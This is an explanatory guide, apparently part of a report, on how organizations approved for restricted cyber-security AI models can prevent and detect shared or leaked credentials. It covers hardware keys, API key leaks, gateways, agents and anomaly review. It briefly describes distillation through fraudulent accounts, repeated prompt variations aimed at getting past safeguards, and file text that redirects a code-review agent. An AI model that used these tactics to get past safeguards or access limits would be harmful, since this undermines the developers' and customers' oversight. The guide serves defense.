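A willing holder can get around all of these measures. They can sign in and hand over the laptop, or run a colleague's prompts and send back the answers. But a hardware key limits how long the borrower has access each time the holder helps. If a holder lends a password that the company changes every 90 days, the borrower may have access for up to 90 days. If the holder uses their key to open a 12-hour session for the borrower, the access lasts at most 12 hours. The borrower then needs the holder's help again, and the holder may get tired of helping or reconsider.

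Hardware keys also make it harder to sell an account. Mitchell mentions account resale among the growing threats behind OpenAI's rule. A seller can send a password to a stranger in seconds, but would have to mail a hardware key and could no longer use it themselves.

### Evidence on compromise and on sharing

There is good evidence that stronger sign-in prevents account theft. In 2019 Google reported research with two American universities on the extra checks it makes when a sign-in looks suspicious. Codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones, while prompts on a user's phone stopped 99 percent of bulk attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on hardware keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor authentication of any kind cut the risk of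 compromise by about 99 percent among the business accounts they examined. People who choose stronger protection may also be more careful in other ways, so these figures may slightly overstate the effect of the measures themselves.

In a 2022 phishing campaign, attackers texted employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, a link to a fake sign-in page, and three of them entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't get in, because every employee had a hardware key. A similar attack at about the same time succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. There is less evidence on stolen sessions. Google has reported a significant fall in session theft among sessions protected by its new credentials, but hasn't published a rate.

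None of these studies measured sharing, and their results don't carry over to it. The keys stopped strangers from getting into the accounts of people who had been phished, but a holder who wants to give a colleague access can use the key to do so. No published study appears to compare how often people share logins before and after an organization introduces hardware keys.

The closest evidence suggests that convenience matters more than the type of credential. In 2007 *Computer Weekly* reported that a hospital trust in Warwickshire, England, had let emergency staff share smartcards, which also hold a secret in a chip, because signing in to a new records system took a minute or more. The cards were personal, and the rules forbade sharing them. Short sessions could lead a security team to share credentials too if signing in interrupts urgent work, so the administrator should time a sign-in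 before shortening sessions.

Netflix made the largest known effort against willing sharing, and it relied on identifying devices rather than on stronger sign-in. In early 2023 it estimated that more than 100 million households were sharing accounts. It began using internet addresses, device identifiers and account activity to judge whether a device belonged to the subscriber's household, and it charged for people outside the household. Netflix gained 5.9 million subscribers in the quarter when it extended the charge to the United States and most other countries. New subscriptions don't directly measure sharing, and Netflix could offer borrowers a legal alternative, as an approved organization does when it gives them their own seats.

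## Control API keys, service accounts and shared gateways

Single sign-on and hardware keys work only when a person is there to sign in, so a program that runs unattended usually sends an API key with every request instead. Unlike a hardware key's signature, an API key is the same string every time, so a copy works as well as the original.

Copies of an API key are hard to count because an engineer may put the same key in a settings file, a script and a build system within a week. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analyzed data that a malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 infected machines (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 59 percent of the machines were shared build servers rather than personal computers.

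Many keys are never tied to a person because they belong to a service account, an account for a program. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes such an account as providing "system access rather than representing an individual user". An administrator who sees the name "nightly-scan" in the records still has to find out who started the scan and who reads the results.

### How many keys leak, and how long they last

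GitGuardian searched about 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) made in 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It found 28.65 million new secrets, of which 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, 81 percent more than in 2024. The AI category includes web search, voice and workflow services as well as model developers. GitGuardian also added many AI-specific detectors that year, so broader detection may explain part of the rise. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle credentials, cautions that the company's previous count was a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that finding a secret doesn't prove that it worked.

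GitGuardian tested some of the leaked secrets it found and reports that 64 percent of those that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. For secrets from 2025 the figure was 77 percent, so owners who don't cancel a leaked secret in the first year mostly seem to leave it active. Both percentages cover all types of secrets, not only AI keys.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, provide narrower but firmer evidence, because they checked with the issuing service whether each credential still worked. They searched about ten million websites as loaded in a browser and found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, of which 181 worked. They didn't test Anthropic keys. Across the 14 services they tested, working credentials had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. OpenAI keys had been public for less time, perhaps partly because OpenAI's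 API is newer than most of the other services.

The researchers then wrote to the owners. Within two weeks about half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but owners had cancelled only 26 percent of those that worked. Anyone who saved a key can still use it after it disappears from the page, so an administrator who finds a leak should cancel the key before cleaning up.

*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the network traffic of 444 iPhone apps with AI features and found that 282 had an exposed credential or a server that accepted requests from anyone. The researchers confirmed that 146 were fully exploitable. Three months after they notified the developers, those responsible for 28 percent of the 282 apps had fixed the problem.

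All three studies measure exposure to strangers. The closest evidence on sharing between colleagues comes from companies that use GitGuardian's tools. In 2025, 28 percent of their incidents occurred entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and document tools, where people often paste credentials during urgent troubleshooting. Someone who pastes a key into a chat channel shares it with everyone in the channel, including people who join later. These figures cover all kinds of credentials, and no published count seems to separate out the keys that give access to a restricted model.

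### Limit each key to one project

An OpenAI key works only in the project it belongs to, and an administrator can choose which models each project may use. So a key that leaks from the bank's customer chatbot can't reach Daybreak if the chatbot has its own project. The approved project should contain only the approved security work, since every key in it can be used to call the restricted version.

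Only an owner of the API organization can turn on Daybreak for a project, but the project's owner can add members, and members can create keys. One person may therefore decide which project gets the restricted version while another decides who can use it. The bank could make its security lead responsible for both decisions. It could also manage membership through configuration files, as OpenAI's *Manage projects and access with Terraform* describes, so that an administrator sees each addition before it takes effect.

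On some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, a request must also specify Daybreak, or the standard safeguards apply. This keeps an old script from using the restricted version by accident, but it doesn't stop anyone with a key from requesting that version on purpose.

Anthropic's workspaces have several types of key. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains what happens to each when a person leaves:

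| Type of Anthropic key | Whom it acts as | After the person is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace key (an older type) | Nobody in particular | Keeps working |
| Personal key | The user who owns it | Stops working shortly afterwards |
| Service account key | The service account | Keeps working, even if its creator has left |
| Claude Code key | The member who signed in to Anthropic's coding tool | Stops working |

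Workspace keys should be replaced first. According to Anthropic's *Administration API*, an administrator can list every key, along with any expiry date and any identity it acts as, so keys that have neither are easy to find.

Personal and service account keys can also work in more than one workspace, with each request specifying which one to use. Suppose an analyst created such a key in March and copied it into several tools. If the bank adds the analyst to the approved workspace in November, the key and all its copies can immediately reach the restricted model. An administrator should therefore ask new users to replace their old keys with keys for a single workspace. Organization administrators' keys pose the same problem from the start, because these administrators can enter every workspace.

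Google had a similar problem when some older API keys that companies had put in public web pages turned out to give access to Gemini, its AI model. The companies had stored the keys carelessly because, at the time, the keys didn't give access to anything sensitive. According to the United Nations University (UNU, 2026), Google had begun blocking exposed keys from Gemini by February 2026 but hadn't finished fixing the underlying cause.

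### Accept requests only from known addresses

A customer can give OpenAI a list of network addresses and have it reject API requests from anywhere else. OpenAI requires such a list by default for GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a list can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges and apply to a whole organization or one project. Someone who finds a customer's key on a website can't use it from an address outside the list. OpenAI notes that the list has no effect on people who sign in, so it doesn't help with a stolen ChatGPT session.

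OpenAI checks the IP address it receives, which the customer's own network equipment has already changed. A large office often sends all its traffic from one or two public addresses, and people on the company's VPN (an encrypted connection into its network) may appear to come from the same place. OpenAI then can't use the address to tell an approved analyst from a trainee in the same office or a contractor working at home.

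The list is much more useful if it contains only the address of the server that should hold the key. A colleague who copies the key to a laptop then can't use it there, even inside the building. The server needs its own fixed public address, which the bank may have to arrange. This restriction doesn't stop a colleague who can log in to the server from using the key.

### Replace lasting keys with short-lived tokens

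Workload identity federation removes the stored key altogether. A workload is a running program, such as the bank's code scanner. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describe nearly the same exchange:

1. The bank's cloud platform or identity provider gives the scanner a signed statement of what it is and where it runs.
2. The scanner sends the statement to the AI developer.
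3. The developer checks the signature and compares the statement with a rule that the bank's administrator wrote in advance.
4. If everything matches, the developer returns a token that acts as a particular service account and soon expires.

Anthropic lets the administrator set the token's lifetime between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. The lifetime also depends on how long the original statement has left before it expires. If the rule allows *T* seconds and the statement has *R* seconds left, the token lasts max(60, min(*T*, 2*R*)) seconds. For example, with a one-hour rule and a statement that expires in ten minutes, the token lasts 20 minutes. By default, Anthropic also refuses a statement whose serial number it has already accepted.

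If an engineer pastes one of these tokens into a chat, it will usually have expired before most of the channel reads it, whereas a seven-day key could still work days later. Until the token expires, though, a copy will work on other machines. OpenAI also has a stricter version based on mutual TLS, which requires the program's certificate as well as the token.

The rule in step 3 can be too broad. OpenAI lets a rule accept every name that has a given prefix, so one rule could cover all of the bank's code repositories, including one an intern has just created. OpenAI recommends exact matches and a separate service account for each program. Anthropic warns that the method is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the statements, which is also true of single sign-on.

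If a program's environment contains both an API key and federation settings, Anthropic's software libraries use the key. A program can therefore seem to have moved to short-lived tokens while it still sends the old key. The administrator should confirm which credential the program uses and then delete the key.

### Set expiry dates, rotate keys and scan for leaks

Some programs will need stored keys for a while, and those keys should expire. Administrative keys matter most because they control the organization's settings. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* says that only organization administrators can create them, and that they choose an expiry when they do. In the Claude Console, the permissions on these keys can't be narrowed, so anyone who holds one can add people to an approved workspace. The bank should have very few of them.

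Rotation means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one, which cuts off former staff, forgotten scripts and anyone else with an old copy. If the bank rotates a key every 30 days, a copy made at a random moment works for 15 days on average. GitGuardian reports that companies put rotation off because they don't know what will break. But when an old key stops working, the people who complain are the ones who were using it, and some of them may not be on the list. Rotation does little about a team that shares keys openly, since whoever shared the old key can share the new one.

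Secret scanning searches code and other text for strings that look like keys. GitHub blocks some common types before they become public, but scanning has several blind spots:

- **Finished websites.** Demir and colleagues found that 62 percent of exposures in JavaScript, the language of web pages, appeared only in the files that build tools produce, not in the original source code.
- **Contractors' own accounts.** GitGuardian found that developers linked to 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 secrets it classed as critical or highly sensitive, and that such leaks often come from personal accounts that a client's scanner doesn't cover.
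- **Chat and tickets.** Only 4 percent of the incidents in GitGuardian's customer data appeared both in code and in collaboration tools, so a scan of one misses most of the other.

Private code needs scanning too. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. If a key to the restricted model sits in an internal repository, anyone who can read it can use the model, unless an IP allowlist or another limit stops them.

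### When a cloud company provides the model

A customer that reaches a model through Amazon Bedrock or a similar service uses credentials issued by the cloud company instead of the developer. The developer's project settings don't carry over, so the customer has to set up equivalent limits in its cloud account. It is safest to use a separate account that holds only the approved work, because an administrator of a general-purpose account may be able to give any team permission to call the model.

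Amazon's identity system can issue temporary credentials to a person or program, and its logs can normally show which identity made a call. But the quick-start instructions don't always direct customers to these controls. AWS's documentation page for the model, *Claude Mythos 5*, tells new users to generate a long-term API key, the kind Anthropic is phasing out of its own program, and store it on their machine.

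How much the developer can see also depends on the cloud company's data rules. In June, AWS required customers to turn on data sharing with the developer before using Mythos 5, which they could do only through the API. The Cyber Verification Program's later rule for Bedrock is different, so customers should check which rule applies to their model.

An organization can run a program in a cloud without buying the model there. For example, a scanner on an Amazon server can use its Amazon identity to get a short-lived token from Anthropic and then call Anthropic directly. Anthropic then receives the requests, and its workspace settings apply.

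### Forty developers behind one key

A gateway combines all of these problems. Suppose the European bank has 40 software developers, five of them contractors, who use GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak Blue to fix flaws in the bank's code. OpenAI has approved the 35 employees but hasn't answered the bank's question about the contractors. The gateway forwards all 40 developers' requests under one key. If each developer makes 25 requests a day, 125 of the 1,000 daily requests OpenAI receives come from the contractors.

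OpenAI's records can show the organization, the project, the key, the time, the model and the gateway's network address. They may also contain the text of the requests, depending on the bank's retention terms. Nothing in them distinguishes the contractors' 125 requests from the other 875. OpenAI can't tell whether 40 people use the gateway or 400, and it can stop one of them only by blocking the key, which cuts off everyone.

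The bank may not know much more. In the study by Gao and colleagues, 33 percent of the apps with a leak sent requests through a server that didn't require a credential. Those were consumer apps, and the rate for internal gateways may be quite different. But a gateway that accepts requests from anyone on the office network has the same weakness.

The bank should first make each developer sign in to the gateway through single sign-on. The gateway then issues a personal token that lasts for the working day and records who sent each request. It should also save the request number that OpenAI returns with each response, so the bank can find the sender if OpenAI later asks about a request. The gateway can send the 35 employees' requests to the approved project and the contractors' to an ordinary one with standard safeguards, so the contractors can keep working while the bank waits for an answer.

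None of this changes what OpenAI sees unless the gateway also passes on a user identifier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both accept an optional one with each request. It shouldn't be a name or an email address. The gateway can compute it as *u* = HMAC(*K*, staff number), where HMAC is a standard function that scrambles its input with a secret key *K*. The same person always gets the same *u*, and OpenAI can't recover the staff number from it. An ordinary hash without a secret key would be weaker, because anyone with the staff list could compute all 40 values and match them.

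With identifiers, OpenAI can see that one of the bank's users is behaving differently from the others and ask the bank about that user. The bank can then look up the identifier and block one person instead of 40.

| Set-up | What OpenAI can tell apart | What the bank can tell apart | Smallest group OpenAI can block itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, no gateway sign-in | One gateway | Perhaps the computers on its network | All 40 developers |
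| Personal gateway tokens | One gateway | Each account | All 40 developers |
| Personal tokens and user identifiers | Each identifier | Each account | All 40, unless OpenAI can filter by identifier |
| A separate key for each person | Each key | Each account | One key |

The last arrangement uses no shared key. OpenAI Key Server, an open-source program by the developer hi120ki, gives each signed-in user their own OpenAI key for 24 hours by default, then deletes the key and the service account behind it. A bank would want to review this one-person project carefully, but it shows that individual keys needn't add much work. They do make secrets easier to copy, because every developer holds a real key instead of a token that works only at the gateway. An IP allowlist limited to the bank's network would reduce that risk.

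OpenAI has to trust the identifiers in either case, because the bank's software writes them and could send the same value for everyone or invent 35 different ones. The bank also chooses which service account goes with which person, and it could edit its own logs. Mistakes are probably more common than deliberate deception. A gateway might fill in "unknown" when a sign-in fails, or a script might keep using the token of whoever started it. Two developers who share a gateway token would look like one user, just as they would with a shared password.

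OpenAI could still count the identifiers it receives from each customer. If a customer with 35 approved users sends 47 identifiers, something is wrong, though a count of 35 wouldn't prove that nothing is. An outside auditor could also sign in to the gateway under several test accounts and check that the expected identifiers reach OpenAI. The bank has its own reason to keep accurate records, because they are the only way it can show who misused the key.

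### Agents and pipelines that act for unapproved people

An agent is a program in which a model chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry them out. A pipeline runs fixed steps automatically, for example whenever someone changes the code. Either can use a valid credential for a restricted model on behalf of people who were never approved.

OpenAI allows "approved users or services" to use a key from an approved project, so a program can be a legitimate user. Beyond the internal-use rule, OpenAI doesn't specify who may use that program. Anthropic judges customer services by whether a person can steer the model and see its raw answers, and this test is also useful for services inside a company.

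The bank might run three programs that use the restricted model. The first scans all the bank's code every night with instructions from the red team and sends developers a list of flaws to fix. The developers haven't meaningfully used the model, and the bank may share the findings with them. The second reviews each change when a developer submits it. The instructions are still fixed, but the developer's text goes into the model's input, and text in a file can sometimes redirect an agent. The bank can reduce this risk by returning only findings in a set format and having an approved person review anything unusual. The third is a chat assistant that forwards any employee's question to the restricted model. Every employee who uses it is an unvetted user, even though OpenAI sees a single approved service.

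The third kind can appear without anyone deciding to build it. If the bank's ordinary coding assistant gained permission to call the red team's agent as a tool, any of several hundred employees could reach the restricted model under the agent's credential. To prevent this, the restricted agent should accept calls only from named people and programs, and each call should identify the person who started the chain. RFC 8693, a web standard for exchanging tokens, lets one token name both the person and the program acting for them. The federation tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic issue to API programs identify a service account, so the bank has to keep its own record of the person.

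OpenAI also has a beta feature that lets Codex automation act through a human user's account in the customer's ChatGPT workspace. One rule can map several programs to the same account. If an administrator picks an analyst's account because it already has Daybreak access, the programs' requests will appear to come from the analyst, and nobody will be able to tell them from the analyst's own. A dedicated service account avoids this problem.

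Agents can also leak the credential itself. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) and found credential leaks in 520, about 3 percent. Debug messages accounted for 73.5 percent of the problems. A programmer prints a key to check that it loaded, the agent's software passes all printed output to the model, and the key becomes part of the conversation. Anyone who can read the conversation or question the agent may then be able to get the key.

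*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates one remedy, keeping the key in a vault outside the agent. The agent asks for an action, and a separate component adds the key and makes the call. The model never receives the key, so it can't repeat it. But an unapproved person who can instruct the agent doesn't need the key, so the bank still has to control who can use the agent.

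## Review usage and act on a suspected case

Some people will share access whatever the sign-in rules are, so an approved organization also needs a way to detect this afterwards. The usual method is anomaly review, which means searching usage records for patterns that don't fit the person or program a credential belongs to, then having a human judge the results. The model's developer has records of the requests, while the organization has most of the evidence about who signed in and on which machine.

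### What each side can see

| Record | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Yes, while it retains them | Only if its own plan or software saves them |
| Time, model and size of each request | Yes | Partly, from a usage dashboard or gateway log |
| Network address | The public address | Usually the internal address too |
| Sign-in | The account that the employer vouched for | The account, the sign-in method and often the device |
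| Travel, shifts, leave and job changes | No | Yes |

Suppose an analyst at the European bank sends requests from Lisbon at two in the morning. OpenAI sees an unfamiliar place and an odd hour, but the bank can check her calendar and find that she is at a conference there. In another case, the bank may see an ordinary sign-in from the analyst's own laptop, while only OpenAI can see that her questions have moved from the bank's systems to those of an unrelated company.

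To compare records, the organization and the model provider have to find the same request. OpenAI asks customers who report a technical problem for the organization or workspace, the project, the model, the request ID, and the time with its time zone. The same details would work for a suspected case. The time zone is easy to forget, and a one-hour error can make consecutive sessions appear to overlap.

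### How long the evidence lasts

Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't keep their requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models on June 9, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It now keeps requests to these models and their answers for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the three restricted Mythos versions and their three public Fable counterparts, and describes 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic keeps data longer for a safety investigation or where the law requires it.

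Anthropic designed the rule to catch misuse, but the same records can help with a shared login, since a reviewer can compare an account's activity this week with last week's. Anthropic keeps the requests for only 30 days, so a customer has to work within that time. If the bank reviews accounts every 90 days and someone borrowed a login at a random moment in that period, there is only about a one in three chance that Anthropic still has the requests. A review every week or two leaves time to ask for them. The bank should keep its own sign-in records for longer than Anthropic keeps the requests, because they may be the only records left of an older case.

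By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let some customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The option suits banks and hospitals that can't let an outside company hold their data. But the customer would then hold the evidence about its own staff, and a dishonest administrator might be able to delete it. Anthropic presents the option alongside its public Fable models and doesn't say whether it will cover Mythos.

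Switching on Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps data. A customer has to request zero data retention separately for a particular API organization and type of request. If the bank has zero data retention, its gateway log may hold the only full copy of what people asked.

### Signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | How sharing or theft can cause it | Innocent cause | Who can check |
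|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Two people sign in from different cities or on different shifts | Travel, or a VPN that makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere | Customer, from calendars and network records |
| Overlapping sessions | Two people use the account at once | One person with a laptop and a phone, or an agent running in the background | Customer, from device records |
| Devices | A borrower signs in on another computer | A new or repaired laptop | Customer, from its equipment list |
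| Volume | Several people's work adds up under one name | An automated job, or a busy incident | Both |
| Change of subject | A borrower asks about their own work | A new project or a change of role | Developer sees the change, and the user's manager can explain it |

Overlapping sessions and high volume are weaker signs of credential sharing for AI models than for most office software, because one engineer can start several agents and leave them running. Reviewers therefore do better to compare an account with its own past usage than with the average user's. This doesn't work in the first weeks after a launch, when accounts have no usage history.

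The kind of sharing that is probably most common is also the hardest to detect. Two analysts who sit side by side and work on the same case can share one account without any unusual location, time or topic appearing in the usage logs.

### What developers have published about detection

Anthropic has given the most detailed figures, although they concern organized fraud. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The companies allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

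Anthropic detected the companies' activity from patterns across many requests rather than from any single one. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request many honest customers make, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic then traced the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behavior.

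In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. According to a letter cited in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), the campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account in 45 days, or 26 a day. An engineer could easily send that many, so a volume limit on each account would probably have caught few of these accounts. Finding a campaign like this requires comparing activity across accounts, which only the developer can do.

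Looking for coordinated accounts doesn't help much with a shared seat, which is one account used by several people. In the distillation cases, one operator controlled many accounts that behaved alike. This kind of search is better suited to resale. In one case, a reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic also named security research programs among the routes that fraudsters most often exploited to set up accounts, and it tightened verification for them.

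Anthropic hasn't published how many honest accounts it wrongly suspected, and it can't know how many fraudulent ones it missed. Outsiders need both rates to judge how reliable its detection is. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published these rates for Daybreak either. The Mythos Preview case became public through a press report, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's monitoring works.

No published study seems to measure how well usage records reveal a shared seat on an AI model. Researchers who study recommendation systems have tried to detect shared accounts from viewing or rating histories, but members of a household often have different tastes, which makes them easier to tell apart than two analysts on the same team.

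### Thefts that nobody noticed at first

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, missed a large theft even though it monitored its systems. METR (2026) reports that in March an attacker stole an API key from a server that one of its researchers had set up personally. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, or roughly $29,000 a day. The key gave access only to public models. METR protects its keys to non-public models with stricter controls, and it found no sign that the attacker reached them.

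METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to very high usage and meaningless error messages, so neither seemed alarming. Its dashboard didn't show every user when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. The developer had also given METR the usage for free, so there was no bill and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. An approved organization whose security team runs large automated scans may miss suspicious usage for similar reasons. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and reduced false alarms, so that staff have more reason to pay attention to the alerts they get.

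In October 2026, intruders copied data about Uber's drivers through one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies. The case didn't involve a restricted model, but it shows that alerts can miss intruders who use valid credentials. Fireworks had access to a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for the supplier's work. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes the notification that Uber's lawyers filed with Iowa's attorney general. According to the filing, Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the storage area and had alerting switched on, but "no alerts were triggered" because the intruders used valid credentials and existing data connections.

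The claim about the alerts therefore comes from Uber itself. The filing doesn't specify what the alerts looked for, so it isn't clear whether a simple alert on the volume of outgoing data would have worked. Uber told Oregon's attorney general that it was notifying 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

ITPro reports that Fireworks first identified malicious activity on October 6. The California Attorney General lists October 7 as the date of the breach. RTTNews' *Uber Notifies Drivers After Unauthorized Access To Data Through Third-Party Provider* (2026) reports that Fireworks told Uber on October 9 and that Uber cut its data connections at once. If all three dates are right, a call to Uber on October 6 might have prevented the theft. An approved organization whose suppliers hold credentials for its systems should require them to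 report a suspicion within hours, since its own records may look normal.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when few accounts are shared. Suppose, for illustration, that an organization has 2,000 seats, 1 percent of them are shared, and a test flags 80 percent of the shared seats and 2 percent of the others. The test would flag about 56 seats, of which about 40 would be false alarms.

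| | Seats | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20 | 16 |
| Not shared | 1,980 | About 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | About 56 |

Only 16 of the 56 flagged seats, or 29 percent, are shared. False alarms outnumber real cases because there are 99 times as many ordinary seats as shared ones. In general, if *s* is the proportion of seats that are shared, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of flagged seats that are shared (the test's precision) is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

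A reviewer can raise precision by acting only when a second signal also appears. Suppose the second signal appears in 60 percent of shared seats and 5 percent of others, and is independent of the first test. About 9.6 of the 16 shared seats already flagged would remain, along with about 2 of the 40 ordinary seats. About 83 percent of the remaining flags would be correct, but they would cover only 48 percent of all shared seats. Acting when either signal appears would flag 92 percent of the shared seats, but also about 137 ordinary ones.

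The improvement to 83 percent depends on the two tests being independent, and often they are not. If the first test looks for unfamiliar places and the second for unfamiliar networks, a business trip will trigger both. The second signal may still appear in only 5 percent of all ordinary seats, but in far more of the ordinary seats that the first test flagged. The next table shows the effect if the second signal still appears in 60 percent of the shared seats already flagged.

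| Chance that the second signal appears for an ordinary seat already flagged | Ordinary seats still flagged | Proportion of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2 | 83% |
| 20% | 8 | 55% |
| 50% | 20 | 33% |

At 50 percent, the second signal adds almost nothing to the original 29 percent. Signals with different causes work better together. For example, a change of subject in the developer's records and an unfamiliar laptop in the customer's records are less likely to have the same innocent explanation, though a new employee who takes over a project could still produce both.

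Running the test more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary seat has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65 percent. In practice, many of the alarms would probably come from the same frequent travelers, who would have to explain themselves repeatedly.

The test is far more useful where sharing is likely. In a team where 10 percent of seats are shared, perhaps because new staff wait a month for an account, 82 percent of the test's flags are correct without a second signal. An administrator who knows which teams have long waits should start with those teams. In a tier limited to 75 users, the test would raise about two flags per review, few enough for someone to investigate each one properly.

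### Who should review, and why to ask first

The customer should do most of the reviewing, because it can check for innocent explanations. The developer should look for patterns across customers and pass on what it finds. The reviewer inside the organization shouldn't be the user's team lead, who may have allowed the sharing, or the administrator who created the account. Someone from internal security or audit is a better choice, as long as someone else reviews that person's account. OpenAI suggests naming both the person who runs a first Daybreak task and the person who reviews it. If a customer also does this for its regular tasks, the usage reviewer will already know whom to contact.

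Requests to a model can contain unfinished work, private remarks and sometimes passwords. The reviewer should therefore start with times, devices and volumes, and read the text only if those give real grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's rule for its own staff is a good example, because it limits reading to a few approved people and keeps a log they can't change. In Europe an employer also needs a legal basis for this monitoring, and in Germany the works council normally has a say in it. The bank should settle these questions before the first case, while nobody is under suspicion.

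In the 2,000-seat example, suspending every flagged seat for a day would lock out 40 people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom might be dealing with an incident. A phone call usually settles the matter in minutes, and even at 20 minutes each, all 56 calls would take about 19 hours. The reviewer should ask an open question, such as where the person was working on Tuesday evening, before mentioning the sign-in from another city. A call or a visit is safer than an email, because someone who has stolen the account may also be reading the mailbox.

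Asking warns a guilty account holder, who might delete files or agree on a story with the borrower. The reviewer can limit this risk by saving the records before calling. A few more hours of access for a colleague doing ordinary work causes little harm, so the delay is usually worth accepting.

It is better to suspend access first when a delay could cause serious harm. That applies to signs of theft, requests aimed at systems the organization has no permission to test, a key whose usage is rising quickly, and any suspicion about an administrator's account. A person who can't be reached within a working day should lose access until they answer.

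### Save the records, then cut off the credential

Suppose a Monday review at the bank flags a security analyst's Daybreak Blue account. The account was active in two cities within an hour, and the questions sent from it changed subject. When reached by phone, the analyst says they were at home all weekend and can't explain the second city.

The reviewer first copies the account's sign-in history, the device records and any gateway log, because deleting an account can delete its history. Most of this takes minutes. If the developer keeps requests for only 30 days, the bank should ask it right away to preserve them. If someone is still using the credential, the reviewer should disable it before copying the records.

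METR responded in much this order when it discovered that its key had been stolen. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied it in full, replaced every credential stored there, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company that had issued the key. An outside security firm then checked METR's conclusion that the attacker had taken nothing else.

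Cancelling the one credential may not be enough, because an intruder can use it to create others. METR's attacker had added a second key that gave lasting access to the server. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that Fireworks replaced its credentials and service accounts and tightened its controls on creating new ones. The bank should list everything that the analyst's account created since the first unexplained sign-in, including API keys, invitations and new sign-in methods.

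### How much to switch off

The narrowest suspension that covers the suspected access is usually best.

| Suspension | Who loses legitimate access | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One seat | One person | A lent login or a stolen session |
| One API key | Every person and program that depends on it | A leaked key with a known purpose |
| One project or role | Everyone in it, including scheduled scans | Copies of several keys in unknown places |
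| Whole organization | All approved users | A compromised identity system, or management that is selling access |

Suspending the flagged analyst's seat is enough. If the suspicion concerned the bank's gateway, OpenAI could block nothing smaller than the key, which would cut off all 40 developers. An owner of the API organization could also turn Daybreak off for the whole project, but OpenAI says that changes to a project's settings can take about 15 minutes to apply, so the bank should cancel a stolen key directly.

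Replacing a key is often less disruptive than suspending access. In May 2026, Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, found suspicious activity in one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It locked that account and replaced its own credentials. According to *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026), it also told customers to replace the AI keys they had stored with it. This affected many people, but each customer could keep working once it had a new key.

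A wide suspension makes sense when nobody yet knows how far an intruder got. Also in May, METR learned from a tip that criminals were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. It shut down nearly all of its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the attack. Such a shutdown is very disruptive for a research organization, and would be more so for a bank whose security team needs the model to respond to the same attack.

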